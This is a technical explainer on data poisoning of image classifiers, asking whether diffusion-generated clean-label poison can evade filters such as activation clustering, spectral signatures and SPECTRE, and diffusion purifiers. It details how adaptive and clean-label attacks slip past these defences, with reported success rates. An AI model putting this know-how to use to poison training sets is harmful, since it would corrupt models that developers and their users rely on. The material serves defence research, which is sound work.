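# Can poisoned data made with diffusion models defeat data-cleaning defences?

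## How poisoned training data works and where diffusion models come in

Data poisoning means placing harmful samples in a training set to change the behaviour of the model trained on it. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning became a wider concern when developers began to train image models on pictures scraped from the web with little human checking. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe that dataset builders often accept data from strangers, whom ordinary computer security tries to keep out. An attacker can leave corrupted images on a public page and wait for a crawler to collect them.

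Many defences clean the data by throwing out suspicious samples or by rewriting every image to try to remove hidden signals. Throwing out samples relies on the premise, stated by NIST, that poisoned samples typically differ from ordinary ones. Diffusion models, the technology behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, weaken that premise because they can produce new images that look natural and fit their labels. Goldblum and colleagues had already listed inconspicuous poison as an open problem in 2020, and wrote that existing detection methods often fail on it.

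### What poisoning can aim at

Take a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs.

The crudest attack, availability poisoning, lowers the classifier's overall accuracy. The attacker corrupts or mislabels so many training images that the model misclassifies signs of every kind. The attacker often has to poison a large share of the data, and developers usually notice because routine accuracy checks show the drop.

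Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen test input, without a trigger. For example, an attacker could make the model label one particular photograph of a stop sign "speed limit". The model would still label every other stop sign correctly, so a test on thousands of images would not reveal the attack.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular signal, the trigger, is present. In 2017, Gu and colleagues built a backdoored traffic-sign classifier that labelled stop signs with a small yellow sticker as speed-limit signs and otherwise behaved normally. A backdoor can affect many more images than targeted poisoning, because it works on any stop sign the attacker can put a sticker on. It is also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to tamper with the training data and then get the trigger in front of the finished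 model.

An attacker with any of these aims can use clean-label poison, which consists of samples that look correctly labelled. In the older, dirty-label approach, the attacker adds photographs of stop signs with yellow stickers and labels them "speed limit". Anyone who opens the files can see the mistake. A clean-label attacker instead adds correctly labelled pictures of speed-limit signs and makes harmful changes to the pixels that are hard to see. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the method as working on the model's feature representations instead of on the label.

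One version of this, feature collision, uses correctly labelled images to cause a misclassification. A neural network turns each image into latent features, the numbers it computes internally to represent an input, and assigns labels to regions of that feature space. Suppose a few speed-limit pictures carry faint changes that move their latent features close to those of the chosen stop-sign photograph. During training, the network learns to label that region "speed limit", so it gives the stop sign the same label. Some clean-label backdoors also keep the trigger out of the training set, so searching the training images for a yellow sticker would find nothing.

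*NT-ML* (2025), a paper on a backdoor defence, reports that clean-label backdoors are harder to spot but succeed less often than those with altered labels. Tampering can still be visible when the label is correct. Attackers usually start from a base image and keep within a perturbation bound, a limit on how far the poisoned image may differ from it. A common bound is 16/255 per pixel value, which lets each value move by at most 16 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Goldblum and colleagues criticise many attacks described as clean-label for allowing changes large enough to visibly corrupt the images.

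### What the attacker controls and knows

An attack result means little without its threat model, which sets out what the experimenters assume the attacker can do. NIST distinguishes between control over training samples, their labels and test inputs. Control over labels is often the least realistic of these. In NIST's example of malware classification, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures supply the label.

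The amount of data an attacker controls matters as much as the kind of access. This amount, called the poison budget, is given as a number of training samples or as a share, which depends on the total used. *NT-ML* divides the number of poisoned samples by the size of the whole training set, clean and poisoned together. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes, 50 poisoned images make up 0.1% of the set. If all 50 carry the same label, they make up 1% of that class, so the poisoned share is ten times as high for a defence that examines one class at a time.

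An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the data, the model's architecture and its training settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing. Gray-box covers everything in between. NIST's scheme classes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must pass, as white-box. White-box tests deliberately assume an unrealistic level of knowledge to show how a system holds up in the worst case.

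*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses a threat model typical of research on clean-label attacks. The attacker can access the training set and alter a small part of it, but cannot change labels. The attacker also knows the architecture of the victim's model but not its parameters, and the victim trains a new model from scratch. Access to the training set is a fair assumption for a dataset published in full, but a generous one for a private crawl of the web, where an outsider may know neither the other images nor the exact task. An attack's success also depends on how the victim trains the model. Goldblum and colleagues cite a benchmark in which many poisoning methods did worse than reported once the architecture, optimiser or data augmentation differed from the original experiment.

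### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise step by step. It learns to do so from images that its developers have deliberately buried in noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, give the forward, noise-adding half in a single formula:

x_t = √(ā_t) · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image with its pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, ε is random Gaussian noise of the same size, and x_t is the noisy image at step t. As t grows, ā_t shrinks from close to 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise grows stronger. Ho and colleagues use 1,000 steps. On their schedule, the original image has a weight of about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000, when almost only noise remains.

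The network learns the reverse half. In training, the developers take an image, pick a step at random, mix in the matching amount of noise and have the network predict that noise. They repeat this until the predictions are good. To make a new image, they start from pure noise, have the network estimate the noise in it, remove part of that estimate, add a little fresh noise and move to the next lower step. The last step produces an image that resembles the training images but need not copy any of them.

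The forward formula also explains why someone might use a diffusion model to clean an image. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a perturbation bound of 16/255 allows each value to shift by about 0.125. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the typical size of the added noise reaches 0.125 at around step 35 of 1,000, when a person would still easily recognise the picture. Adding noise could therefore mask a faint hidden signal, and running the reverse steps could then recover much the same picture. This is only an intuition, and experiments have to show whether the process removes the harmful signal.

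Without guidance, a diffusion model produces whatever its training makes likely. Guidance steers its steps towards images that score well on an added objective. In classifier guidance, a separate image classifier scores the half-finished image at every step, and its gradient, the direction of change that would raise its score for "speed-limit sign", is used to adjust the next step. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removes the separate classifier. One network learns to predict the noise both with and without the class label, and the difference between the two predictions gives the direction of the adjustment. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted this technique. It also explains that the images are better than with classifier guidance because a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label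 right, whereas a generative model has to account for all of it.

The more general method that mattered for poisoning came from *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023), which showed how to steer an existing diffusion model with any off-the-shelf network. At each step, the method uses the diffusion model's estimate of the finished picture, which is rough but good enough for an ordinary network to score. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) places it at the head of a family of methods that steer generation with outside models or a user-defined loss, without retraining. A loss is a number to minimise, and the mathematics allows one that serves a harmful goal.

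### Three uses that are easy to confuse

Diffusion models turn up in the poisoning literature in different roles, and evidence about one role says little about the others.

An attacker can use an unpoisoned diffusion model to make poisoned training data for another model, usually a classifier. Souri and colleagues steer a diffusion model weakly with a poisoning objective, so that it produces natural-looking images of the right class that are already close to effective poisons. They then use these as base images for existing attacks. Earlier work had tried other generators for similar purposes, including generative adversarial networks and autoencoders. The perturbation bound still holds with synthetic base images, but the attacker measures it from an image that is in no public collection, so defenders cannot compare the poisoned image with a clean original.

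Diffusion models can themselves be poisoned. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this by changing only the training data. In one experiment, they added a trigger pattern to images from other classes and captioned them as garbage trucks, poisoning 10% of the training set. When they asked the model for a photo of a garbage truck, 73.4% of the generated images contained the trigger, and most of those did not show a garbage truck. A standard measure of image quality hardly changed for other prompts. These results are about generated images, and they do not show whether a filter would catch poison aimed at a classifier.

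Finally, a defender can use a diffusion model to clean suspect images by adding noise and regenerating them. Two of the earlier defences that Pan and colleagues review remove triggers this way. Pan and colleagues also found that a poisoned generator reproduced the trigger more often than it had appeared in the training data, so they propose inspecting generated images to detect poisoning.

### Where defences step in

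Defences act at different points between data collection and the use of the finished model. Each relies on the poison having a particular property, so there is no reason to expect it to work against an attack that removes that property.

| Family | When it acts | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Before training | Poisoned samples stand out from clean ones |
| Purifiers | Before training or at test time | The hidden signal is more fragile than the picture |
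| Changed training | During training | The attack needs a few samples, or an exact pattern, to have strong influence |
| Trigger detection | At test time | The trigger overrides everything else in the input |
| Inspection and repair | Mostly after training | A backdoor leaves traces in the model's behaviour or neurons |

Filters score training samples and discard the suspicious ones. Some compare raw pixels, while others, such as Spectral Signatures, look for outliers among latent features.

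Purifiers alter inputs to remove hidden signals. An early purifier passed each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it imperfectly.

Some defences keep all the data but change how the model is trained, to try to stop the poison from affecting it. Strong augmentation alters the training images, for instance by blending pairs of them (mixup), which disrupts triggers and fine perturbations. DP-SGD limits how much any single sample can change the model and adds random noise to the gradients, which reduces accuracy somewhat. A few of these defences, such as taking a majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, also provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction.

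STRIP is the standard example of trigger detection at test time. It blends an incoming image with several harmless ones and compares the model's predictions for the blends. For an ordinary stop sign, the predictions vary. If they stay the same across all the blends, STRIP rejects the input on the assumption that a trigger is causing the prediction.

Inspection and repair defences look for the backdoor in the model itself. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest change that would make the model assign images to that class, and treats a class with an unusually small change as backdoored. It needs some clean images and full access to the model's parameters. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then trains the model a little further on clean data. The further training is necessary because, as Goldblum and colleagues report, pruning alone could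 not remove the backdoor without a serious loss of performance. Adversarial neuron pruning perturbs the model's weights and removes the neurons most sensitive to the perturbation. Anti-backdoor learning starts earlier than the other methods. It picks out the training samples that the model fits with the smallest loss, since a trigger may have made them easy to learn, and then has the model unlearn them.

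Several of these methods don't apply to targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger for STRIP to detect or Neural Cleanse to reconstruct. Some headline claims are therefore narrower than they sound. Souri and colleagues write that their attacks bypass all seven defences they tested, but they tested all seven only against their backdoor attack. For the targeted attack, they tabulate results for three: Spectral Signatures, DP-SGD and augmentation.

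### What "bypass" can mean

"Bypass" has at least three senses in this literature. It can mean that the defence flags neither the poisoned samples nor the model, that the defence weakens the attack but the attack still works some of the time, or that the defence has no effect on the attack. A reader who assumes the last sense will often overestimate the attack.

In the backdoor tests by Souri and colleagues, the attack's success varied widely with the defence. With 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and no defence, the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's answer, was 47.71%. The attack fully bypassed Neural Cleanse, which changed neither that rate nor accuracy on clean images, as one would expect if the method found nothing to fix. STRIP lowered the rate to 39.21%. Spectral Signatures lowered it to 16.21%, a cut of about two thirds, while clean accuracy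 fell from 92.15% to 90.13%. Many defenders would accept that loss of accuracy, even though roughly one attempt in six still succeeded.

Clean accuracy should be reported alongside the attack's success rate because most defences can be made stricter, which can lower both. Adversarial neuron pruning reduced the attack's success rate to 29.89%, but clean accuracy fell to 82.52%, almost ten points below the undefended model, and few developers would ship the result. Souri and colleagues say they tuned the defences to keep accuracy high, and that stricter settings could weaken the attack far more. Their choice is sensible because a defence is of little use if it ruins the model. However, their finding that the attack bypasses a defence applies to a particular setting, and a bank screening cheques might choose a different one from a photo-sorting app.

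A filter's false positives, the clean samples it wrongly discards, also matter. For example, if a filter catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, then on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisons it would remove 45 poisons and about 2,500 clean images. Fewer than one in fifty flagged images would be poisoned. The developer might accept that loss for the sake of automatic cleaning, but nobody could use the flagged images as proof of an attack. A filter can also defeat the attack without catching every poison, because the five that remain may be too few to have any effect.

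More poison generally makes an attack stronger, but it may also give a filter more to find, so a success rate at a poison budget of 0.1% of the training set cannot be compared directly with one at 10%. Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. For a backdoor, every test image with the trigger on it is an attempt, so one trained model yields many. For targeted poisoning, an attempt is a whole training run aimed at one image. This takes a lot of compute, so a reported rate may be based on a small number of runs, and a gap of 20 points between two defences may reflect different outcomes in only a handful of them.

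## Tests of filters that discard suspicious samples

A filter may tell poisoned samples from clean ones by their pixels, their latent features in a network, how easily a model learns them, or where the images came from. Defenders have mostly tested filters that use latent features, usually on mislabelled images with a small fixed trigger. Poison that looks natural and has the right label is a different problem, so the type of poison in each test matters as much as the detection rate.

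### Pixels and frequencies

The most direct filter would look for the poison in the pixels. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a trigger in the corner of 10% of the images in each class. They split each class into two groups by pixel similarity, which separated poisoned from clean images with only 58.6% accuracy, compared with 90% for a filter that flagged nothing. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ran their own filter on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and found the signal too weak to detect. Photographs of one class vary so much that a small trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

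A frequency check breaks an image down into regular waves, from broad ones that carry the large shapes to fine ones that carry edges and grain, and flags images in which one wave is unusually strong. It suits triggers that repeat across the picture. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested other filters on one such trigger, a set of faint stripes. The stripes put nearly all their energy into a single frequency, so the average spectrum of the poisoned images should show a peak there, though the paper did not run that check. A patch or a natural-looking object spreads its energy over many frequencies and would be harder to find this way. An artefact check uses similar tools to look for marks left by an image generator, such as a faint regular grid. It can help show where an image came from, but not whether the image is harmful.

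In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in pixels, latent features and model parameters. No family of attacks left small traces in all three. The clean-label attacks changed the pixels a lot and left low to moderate traces in latent features. This doesn't show that pixel checks would work better against them, because the pixel measurements compare each triggered image with its untouched original, which a defender doesn't have. One of the two clean-label attacks, Narcissus, also makes smaller changes to the training images than to the test images, and a filter checks only the training images. None of the ten attacks used a diffusion model.

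### Activation clustering

Latent features gave much better results. In activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data, including the poison, then runs every training image through it and records the outputs of the last hidden layer. For each class, the defender compresses these outputs to about ten numbers per image and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the images into two groups by similarity. The network labels a clean speed-limit sign by its shape and digits, but it labels a mislabelled stop sign "speed limit" because of the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected that difference to show in the last layer.

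K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. One clue is their relative size, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and no clean class scored above 0.11, but one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect group and then use it to label that group, which exposed mislabelled stop signs because the retrained network classified them as stop signs.

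That last check works only if the poisoned samples are mislabelled. A clean-label poison already has the label that a clean model would give it, so the retrained network should predict the same label and the check would classify the group as harmless.

On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of images as clean or poisoned. On a set of traffic signs, it made no mistakes when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not plant the backdoor in the traffic-sign model with 10% or less, so that test covers only high poisoning rates. Every poisoned image was mislabelled and carried a fixed trigger, and none came from a diffusion model.

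Later work found that the groups are not always distinct. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the latent features of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the silhouette test to triggers that work on unpoisoned models. Many clean sets scored higher than sets containing triggered images, so a threshold low enough to catch the triggered sets would also have flagged clean data.

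### Spectral signatures, step by step

Tran and colleagues gave each image a score instead of sorting images into groups. Their method also starts from a network trained on the untrusted data, and then treats each class separately:

1. Take the latent features of every image in the class and subtract the class average.
2. Find the direction in which the centred features spread out most. In mathematical terms this is the top singular vector, v.
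3. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, s = ((r − r̄) · v)², where r is the image's feature vector and r̄ the class average.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose a class has one poisoned image and four clean ones, and the network computes only two features for each. The class average is (4, 4).

| Image | Features | Centred | Score |
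|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 3) | (−3, −1) | 9 |
| Clean B | (1, 5) | (−3, 1) | 9 |
| Clean C | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean D | (3, 5) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Poison | (12, 4) | (8, 0) | 64 |

The first feature varies most, so v points along it and each sample's score is the square of its first centred number. The poison has by far the highest score.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the squared distance between the average features of the poisoned and clean images is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the averages to lie about 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poison, and about 24σ apart if 1% is, which is 50 images in a CIFAR-10 class. The filter can also work at smaller distances, but the distance needed for the guarantee grows as the poisoned share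 shrinks, which favours an attacker who poisons few images.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, using single pixels or small shapes as triggers. The filter usually left at most a few poisoned images. In the worst case with their main network, 57 of 250 survived, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained on clean data.

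The method discards more clean data than these figures suggest. The defender has to guess how many images are poisoned, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a guess of 250, the filter removes 3,750 images from CIFAR-10, of which at least 3,500, or 7% of the training set, are clean.

Clean-label poison with a hidden trigger was much harder to find. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the researchers gave the filter the class that contained the poison and had it select 135 of about 800 images, including 100 poisons. For most pairs of classes it found none, although picking at random would have caught around 15. Tran and colleagues did not test their filter on generated poisons. It weakened the attack that Souri and colleagues built with diffusion, but did not stop it.

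### SPECTRE and robust covariance

Spectral signatures can fail even when the poison stands out. Hayase and colleagues trace this to clean images that vary strongly in some unrelated direction. If the second feature of the clean images in the example above took the values −6 and 14 instead of 3 and 5, the features would vary most along the second feature. The poison would still be at (12, 4) and the class average at (4, 4), so every clean image would score 100 and the poison would score 0. The filter would then discard clean images and keep the poison.

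Hayase and colleagues found that an attack using 125 single-pixel poisons in a CIFAR-10 class succeeded 62.7% of the time without a defence and 83.4% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures.

Their remedy, SPECTRE, first rescales the features so that clean images spread equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the modified example, the clean images have an average of (2, 4) and typical deviations of 1 and 10. After rescaling, they lie at (±1, ±1) and the poison lies at (10, 0). Each clean image now scores 1, and the poison scores 100.

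In practice the defender doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the clean average and spread with robust statistics, which a small share of bad samples cannot distort much. Reliable estimates need on the order of the square of the number of features in samples. Hayase and colleagues' network has 4,096 features, so it would need millions of images per class, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000. SPECTRE therefore compresses the features first and chooses the number of dimensions automatically.

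It also replaces the single direction v with a weighted mix of directions. If h is an image's whitened feature vector and Σ the covariance of all the whitened images, the score is

s = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

With α at 0, the score depends only on the length of h and misses weak signals. With α very large, it depends only on the direction of greatest spread and misses poison that spreads over several directions. Hayase and colleagues therefore set α to 4. SPECTRE also uses these scores to identify the attacker's target class, and removes images only from that class.

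The tests included clean-label poisons, in which the attacker makes an image hard to recognise as its class and then adds a small black-and-white patch to each corner, so that the network learns to rely on the patches. One version changes the image's pixels within a set limit to make it hard to recognise. Another uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator, to blend it with another image. The table shows how many poisons each filter removed from a CIFAR-10 class.

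| Poison | Number added | Attack success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel change | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Pixel change | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Pixel change | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| GAN | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| GAN | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

SPECTRE found every poison, but it also discarded about 125 clean images when there were 250 poisons. It was given the true number of poisons, which a real defender would have to guess. The GAN test is the closest precedent here for diffusion-made poison, and it suggests that generating an image does not by itself hide it from a latent-feature filter. But the training images contained the corner patches, which gave the network an easy shortcut to learn. Hayase and colleagues did not test an attack that keeps its trigger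 out of the training set, which would provide no such shortcut.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later tested SPECTRE on distilled datasets, which condense a large training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE detected the poison in a set distilled from photographs of house numbers but could not separate it from clean samples in one distilled from CIFAR-10.

### The latent separability assumption

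Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in the features of a model trained on both. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence needs an assumption of this kind, because without one "backdoored" has no definite meaning for a detector.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, set out to stop poisoned and clean images from forming separate clusters in a network's latent space. They give two reasons why these clusters usually form. A trigger has to outweigh everything else in an image to change its label, so the network learns an unusually strong signal for it. The network can also fit the poisoned images with a separate rule that ignores their content. Qi and colleagues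 removed both conditions by leaving correct labels on some of the triggered images. The trigger alone then no longer predicts the label, so the network has to consider the rest of the image too. They also varied and weakened the trigger in the training data but used the full trigger at test time.

They compared two versions of this attack with six existing ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisons, or 0.3% of the training set, and the new attacks also added 150 or 300 correctly labelled images with triggers. The SCAn filter is a statistical refinement of clustering. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisons removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

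| Attack | Success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.9% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 100% / 1.1% | 99.1% / 1.0% | 100% / 0.8% |
| Blended pattern | 89.0% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 87.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% / 40.8% | 33.3% / 62.2% | 66.7% / 32.9% | 100% / 1.6% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 78.2% | 6.9% / 69.0% |
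| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% / 93.1% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 94.8% |

An ordinary blended pattern, with no adaptation, defeated both activation clustering and SCAn. The two filters' clean-label figures are averages over three runs, and values of exactly one third and two thirds suggest that each filter caught everything in some runs and nothing in others. SPECTRE stopped all six existing attacks and discarded only 0.2% of the clean images, compared with more than 4% for spectral signatures, but it was almost useless against the two adaptive attacks.

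These results show that backdoor poison doesn't have to separate from clean data in latent space, but they don't show that it never does. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000, their attacks became much easier to detect. Even with the smaller number, a boundary drawn with knowledge of which images were poisoned showed some difference between the two groups. The attacks also relied on mislabelled images, and none of the images came from a diffusion model.

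Later studies narrowed the finding further. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, Adaptive-Patch with 0.3% of the training set poisoned succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% of the time on three other datasets. Adaptive-Blend succeeded between 54% and 82% of the time on those three. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a detector that tries to separate the backdoor's signal from the ordinary features of the target class, and reports that it performs very well against Adaptive-Blend. The detector only identifies whether a backdoor exists, so a developer would still have to find the poisoned images or repair the model.

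Whether these filters catch diffusion-made poison depends on whether the trained network represents it differently from other images of its class. That depends on the whole attack, so making the poison look natural is not enough to defeat the filters.

### The 2026 healthcare-imaging study

Filters can also fail against crude attacks that were not designed to evade them. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combined the two older filters and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection of small chest X-rays. The poisoned images had false labels and a bright 3×3 square in one corner as the trigger. None of them came from a diffusion model.

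The combined score averages two numbers. The first is the image's rank within its class by spectral score, from 0 to 1. The second is 1 if the image falls in the smaller of the two clusters for its class and 0 otherwise. Since k-means splits clean classes too, Tamang ignores the smaller cluster if it contains more than 35% of the class.

The table shows averages over five training runs. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column comes from Tamang's formula for the poisoned share of the target class.

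| Dataset | Poison, share of training set | Poison, share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Poisons found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

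In the last row, both filters failed and the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang offers a likely explanation for the clustering failure. The attacker had added as many poisons as there were clean images in the target class, so neither cluster fell below the 35% limit. At a 5% poisoning rate, poisons made up a third of the class, just under the limit.

Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures fail, but the cause may lie in how the method calculates its score. When half the class is poison, the class average lies midway between the two groups. Both groups are then equally far from the average and differ only in the sign of their projections, which squaring removes. The same effect would also explain why the spectral score gets steadily worse on both datasets as the poison's share of the class grows.

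Adding more poison therefore does not always make it easier to find, at least for filters that assume the poison is a minority. A developer could guard against this failure by checking whether a class has suddenly doubled in size.

False alarms were less predictable. On unpoisoned X-rays, clustering flagged nothing in any run. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a team that trained one model could by chance see a false-positive rate of 0% or as much as 3.5%. Tamang reports the effect of requiring both filters to agree for only one run. In that run, clustering alone found every poisoned image with no false alarms, while requiring agreement found only 61.7% of them.

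### Neighbours and training loss

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes a nearest-neighbour filter, deep k-nearest neighbours, as a defence against clean-label poison made by feature collision. For each training image, the defender finds the others with the most similar latent features and discards the image if its label disagrees with most of theirs. If an attacker has altered a speed-limit picture so that its features resemble those of stop signs, its neighbours will be stop signs and the filter should catch it. The survey names two kinds of feature-based poison as targets, and neither involves a diffusion model. A poisoned image whose features stay within its own class would have neighbours with the same label and would probably pass.

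Loss-based filters, such as the first stage of anti-backdoor learning, flag the images that a model fits most easily. This makes sense for mislabelled images with a fixed patch, because the patch is a shortcut that speeds up learning, but less sense when the training images contain no visible trigger to act as a shortcut.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) adds a check using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If CLIP has a high loss on an image's label, the label probably doesn't fit the image. The researchers also tested two attacks designed to evade the filter, with 5% of the data poisoned. Neither used diffusion-generated images. When the researchers used a patchy trigger of varying strength, many poisons escaped detection, but these mostly had weak triggers, and the filter caught most of the poisons with strong ones.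 CLIP should be least useful against clean-label poisons, because their labels fit the images. For example, a diffusion model prompted for a speed-limit sign will normally produce an image that CLIP also recognises as one.

### Rejecting images because a model made them

If the poisons come from a diffusion model, a defender could try to discard every synthetic image. The defender would need a detector that can tell generated images from photographs, even when they come from generators its developers had never seen. The traces it relies on would also have to survive the resizing and recompression that images undergo on the web. Small images make detection harder because 32×32 pixels leave little room for fine detail. An attacker who perturbs an image after generating it may also disturb the traces. None of the latent-feature studies above included such a detector.

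Most synthetic images are harmless, which would be a problem for even a good detector. Suppose a developer collects a million harmless images from the web, and an attacker adds 500 synthetic poisons. The detector flags 90% of synthetic images and 2% of photographs. These rates and the shares of synthetic images in the first column are invented for illustration.

| Harmless images that are synthetic | Total flagged | Poisons among flagged images | Harmless images lost | Poisons among flagged images, perfect detector |
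|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,450 | 1 in 45 | 2.0% | all |
| 1% | 29,250 | 1 in 65 | 2.9% | 1 in 21 |
| 10% | 108,450 | 1 in 241 | 10.8% | 1 in 201 |
| 50% | 460,450 | 1 in 1,023 | 46.0% | 1 in 1,001 |

In the first row, every false alarm is a photograph, so a better detector would solve the problem. Once a tenth of the harmless images are synthetic, a perfect detector hardly improves on the imperfect one. It correctly flags 100,000 harmless images as synthetic, so a flag is almost no evidence that an image is poisoned.

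The filter could still be useful to someone who doesn't mind the loss, since it removes 450 of the 500 poisons in every row. A developer who already wants to keep generated pictures out of the training set would get this protection with little added downside. A hospital that collects X-rays from its own scanners is in an even better position, since its data should contain no synthetic images and any that turn up deserve investigation. A developer who adds generated images to fill gaps in a dataset can use the filter only on data that came from outside.

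## Tests of purifiers that rewrite images

The simplest purifiers rewrite every image, so they don't need to identify the poisoned ones. This seems well suited to clean-label poison, which gives filters few signs to detect. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, so attackers and defenders can use the same technology.

### Diffusion purification, step by step

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure to protect finished classifiers from adversarial examples, which are test images with small changes that cause a mistake. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, still calls it the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. It has two steps:

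1. Choose a noise level and mix that much noise into the suspect image, using the forward formula.
2. Run the diffusion model's reverse steps from that level back to zero.

Because the reverse steps start from a noisy copy of the image instead of pure noise, they should return something close to the original picture. If x is the clean image and δ the attacker's hidden change, the noisy copy is

x_t = √ā_t · x + √ā_t · δ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

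The noise helps the purifier because it hides small differences before large ones. The shrinking doesn't help, because the formula shrinks the picture and the hidden change by the same factor. At ā_t = 0.9, a change of 16/255 shrinks from about 0.125 to about 0.119, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.316, more than two and a half times the size of the change.

Noise is less effective at hiding a signal that covers many pixels. If the attacker brightens a 10×10-pixel block by the same 16/255, averaging over the 100 pixels leaves the brightening unchanged but makes the noise ten times smaller, because the noise differs from pixel to pixel. The table compares the two cases.

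| ā_t | Weight of the picture | Size of the change | Noise | Change ÷ noise, one pixel | Change ÷ noise, 10×10 block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.119 | 0.316 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.089 | 0.707 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
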